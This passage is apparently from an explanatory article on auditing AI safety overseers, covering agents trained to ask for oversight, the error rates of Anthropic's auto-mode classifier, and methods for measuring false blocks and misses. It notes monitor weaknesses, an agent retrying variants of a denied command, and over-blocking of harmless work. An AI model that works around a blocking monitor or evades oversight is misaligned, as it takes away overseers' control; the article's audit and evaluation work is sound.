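The players avoided this problem in both experiments. In one, the researchers trained an agent to cross a grid, then added lava to the grid. The simulated human could only choose a random move that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

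The other experiment used 144 tasks for an AI assistant, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human overseer. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe points, and the overseer checked at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe points. The rates at safe points directly measure unnecessary intervention, which few of the experiments with learning robots measured. But the designers decided in advance which points were risky and how large the penalties were, and no real person took part.

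The basic shared objective also gives no credit for finishing the task. Every term is zero or negative, so shutting the system down immediately would score almost as well as possible by preventing all future penalties. To address this, the smart-lock task adds 30 to the score for full success and only 6 for stopping the task. The design also assumes a cooperative agent, because the human can't override one that doesn't ask.

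### What the error rates imply when danger is rare

An audit has to estimate both false blocks and misses, and then combine them with the share of actions that are dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions that reach auto mode's classifier is dangerous. With the error rates that Anthropic published, a million actions would give these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
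| Harmless actions blocked | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93.4 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6 | 17 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |

With both stages, the classifier blocks just 0.4% of harmless actions, yet only about 2% of its blocks are correct. Harmless actions are so much more common that even this small share of them outnumbers all the dangerous ones. A low share of correct blocks therefore doesn't prove that an overseer is bad.

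The second stage avoids about 81,000 false blocks but lets through 10.4 additional dangerous actions. That is about 7,800 false blocks avoided per additional miss, so adding the stage is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 7,800 false blocks. If a false block wastes one minute, the break-even point is a miss that loses 130 hours of work. Deleting an old branch of code probably does less harm than that, and leaking a customer database does much more. The break-even point also depends on how common dangerous actions are, and would fall to about 780 false blocks if one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

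The miss rate for the two stages combined could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the first stage's miss rate stays at 6.6%, the break-even point is about 34,000 false blocks at the low end of that range and 3,500 at the high end. Testing about 220 cases instead of 52 would narrow the margin of error on the miss rate to 5 percentage points. The false-block rate is much more certain, because 40 blocks in 10,000 actions suggest a true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

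The choice of cases can matter more than their number. Anthropic took the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so its set omits dangers that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 tasks that left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 unauthorised ones (81%), according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of the misses were file edits that never reach the classifier.

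These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because the test used deliberately ambiguous tasks and most ordinary work isn't ambiguous. In the test, 55% of blocks were correct, compared with 2% in the calculation, even though both error rates were much higher. The share was larger because more than half of the test's actions were unauthorised. An auditor needs a sample of ordinary actions to measure how an overseer affects daily work, and difficult ones to find its weaknesses.

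### Ways to find false blocks

The most direct way to measure false blocks is to collect ordinary actions, have people confirm that they are harmless, and count how many the overseer blocks. The developer shouldn't see the test cases in advance. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research tested auto mode's improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A hidden set of harmless actions would have shown whether the improvement also caused more false blocks.

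People can also review a random sample of real blocks. Reviewers need to see what the user asked for, and they should judge each action without knowing the overseer's decision, since they may otherwise agree with it. Mixing in some allowed actions helps hide the decision. But a random sample of allowed actions is a poor way to find misses, because only about one in 59,000 is a miss at the rates in the calculation. Auditors instead have to plant dangerous actions or concentrate on the allowed actions with the highest estimated risk.

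A developer can test a new overseer by letting it record decisions without enforcing them. The old overseer should stay in charge during the test, because otherwise every dangerous action would go through. The developer can then see what happens after many of the actions the new overseer would have blocked, but not how an agent would react to a denial, for example by trying five versions of the same command.

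The same records help when a developer replaces the model that estimates risk. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections first with the old threshold and then with one chosen for the new estimates. If a new model doubles every risk estimate, the overseer will block many more actions at the old threshold, but doubling the threshold restores its earlier decisions. If the new model instead gives harmless and dangerous actions similar scores, no threshold will separate them reliably.

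Where a miss is tolerable, the overseer can let a small random share of blocked actions run, like the lender's trial loans. Releasing 1% of the 4,083 blocked actions in the calculation would let about 41 through, and on average fewer than one would be dangerous. That would increase the existing 17 misses by about 5%.

Records of overrides and appeals are easy to collect. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors how often Codex users override its reviewer and which commands the reviewer flags most often. If users keep approving a command after the reviewer denies it, the reviewer may well be wrong to block it. But some users approve things they shouldn't, and others give up without appealing, so these records are better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

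The number of blocks by itself is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing people down. If each session contained 26 harmless actions that needed review, a false-block rate of 0.4% would mean that false blocks alone produced a denial in about 10% of sessions.

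An average can also hide a group of users who get most of the false blocks. Suppose security researchers take 5% of harmless actions, and the overseer blocks 4.2% of theirs but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.4%, and the researchers get more than half of all false blocks. A test with 10,000 harmless actions would include about 500 of theirs, which is enough for an auditor to see the difference if the test records who took each action. If the researchers give up and leave, the overall rate falls to 0.2%, although the overseer hasn't changed.
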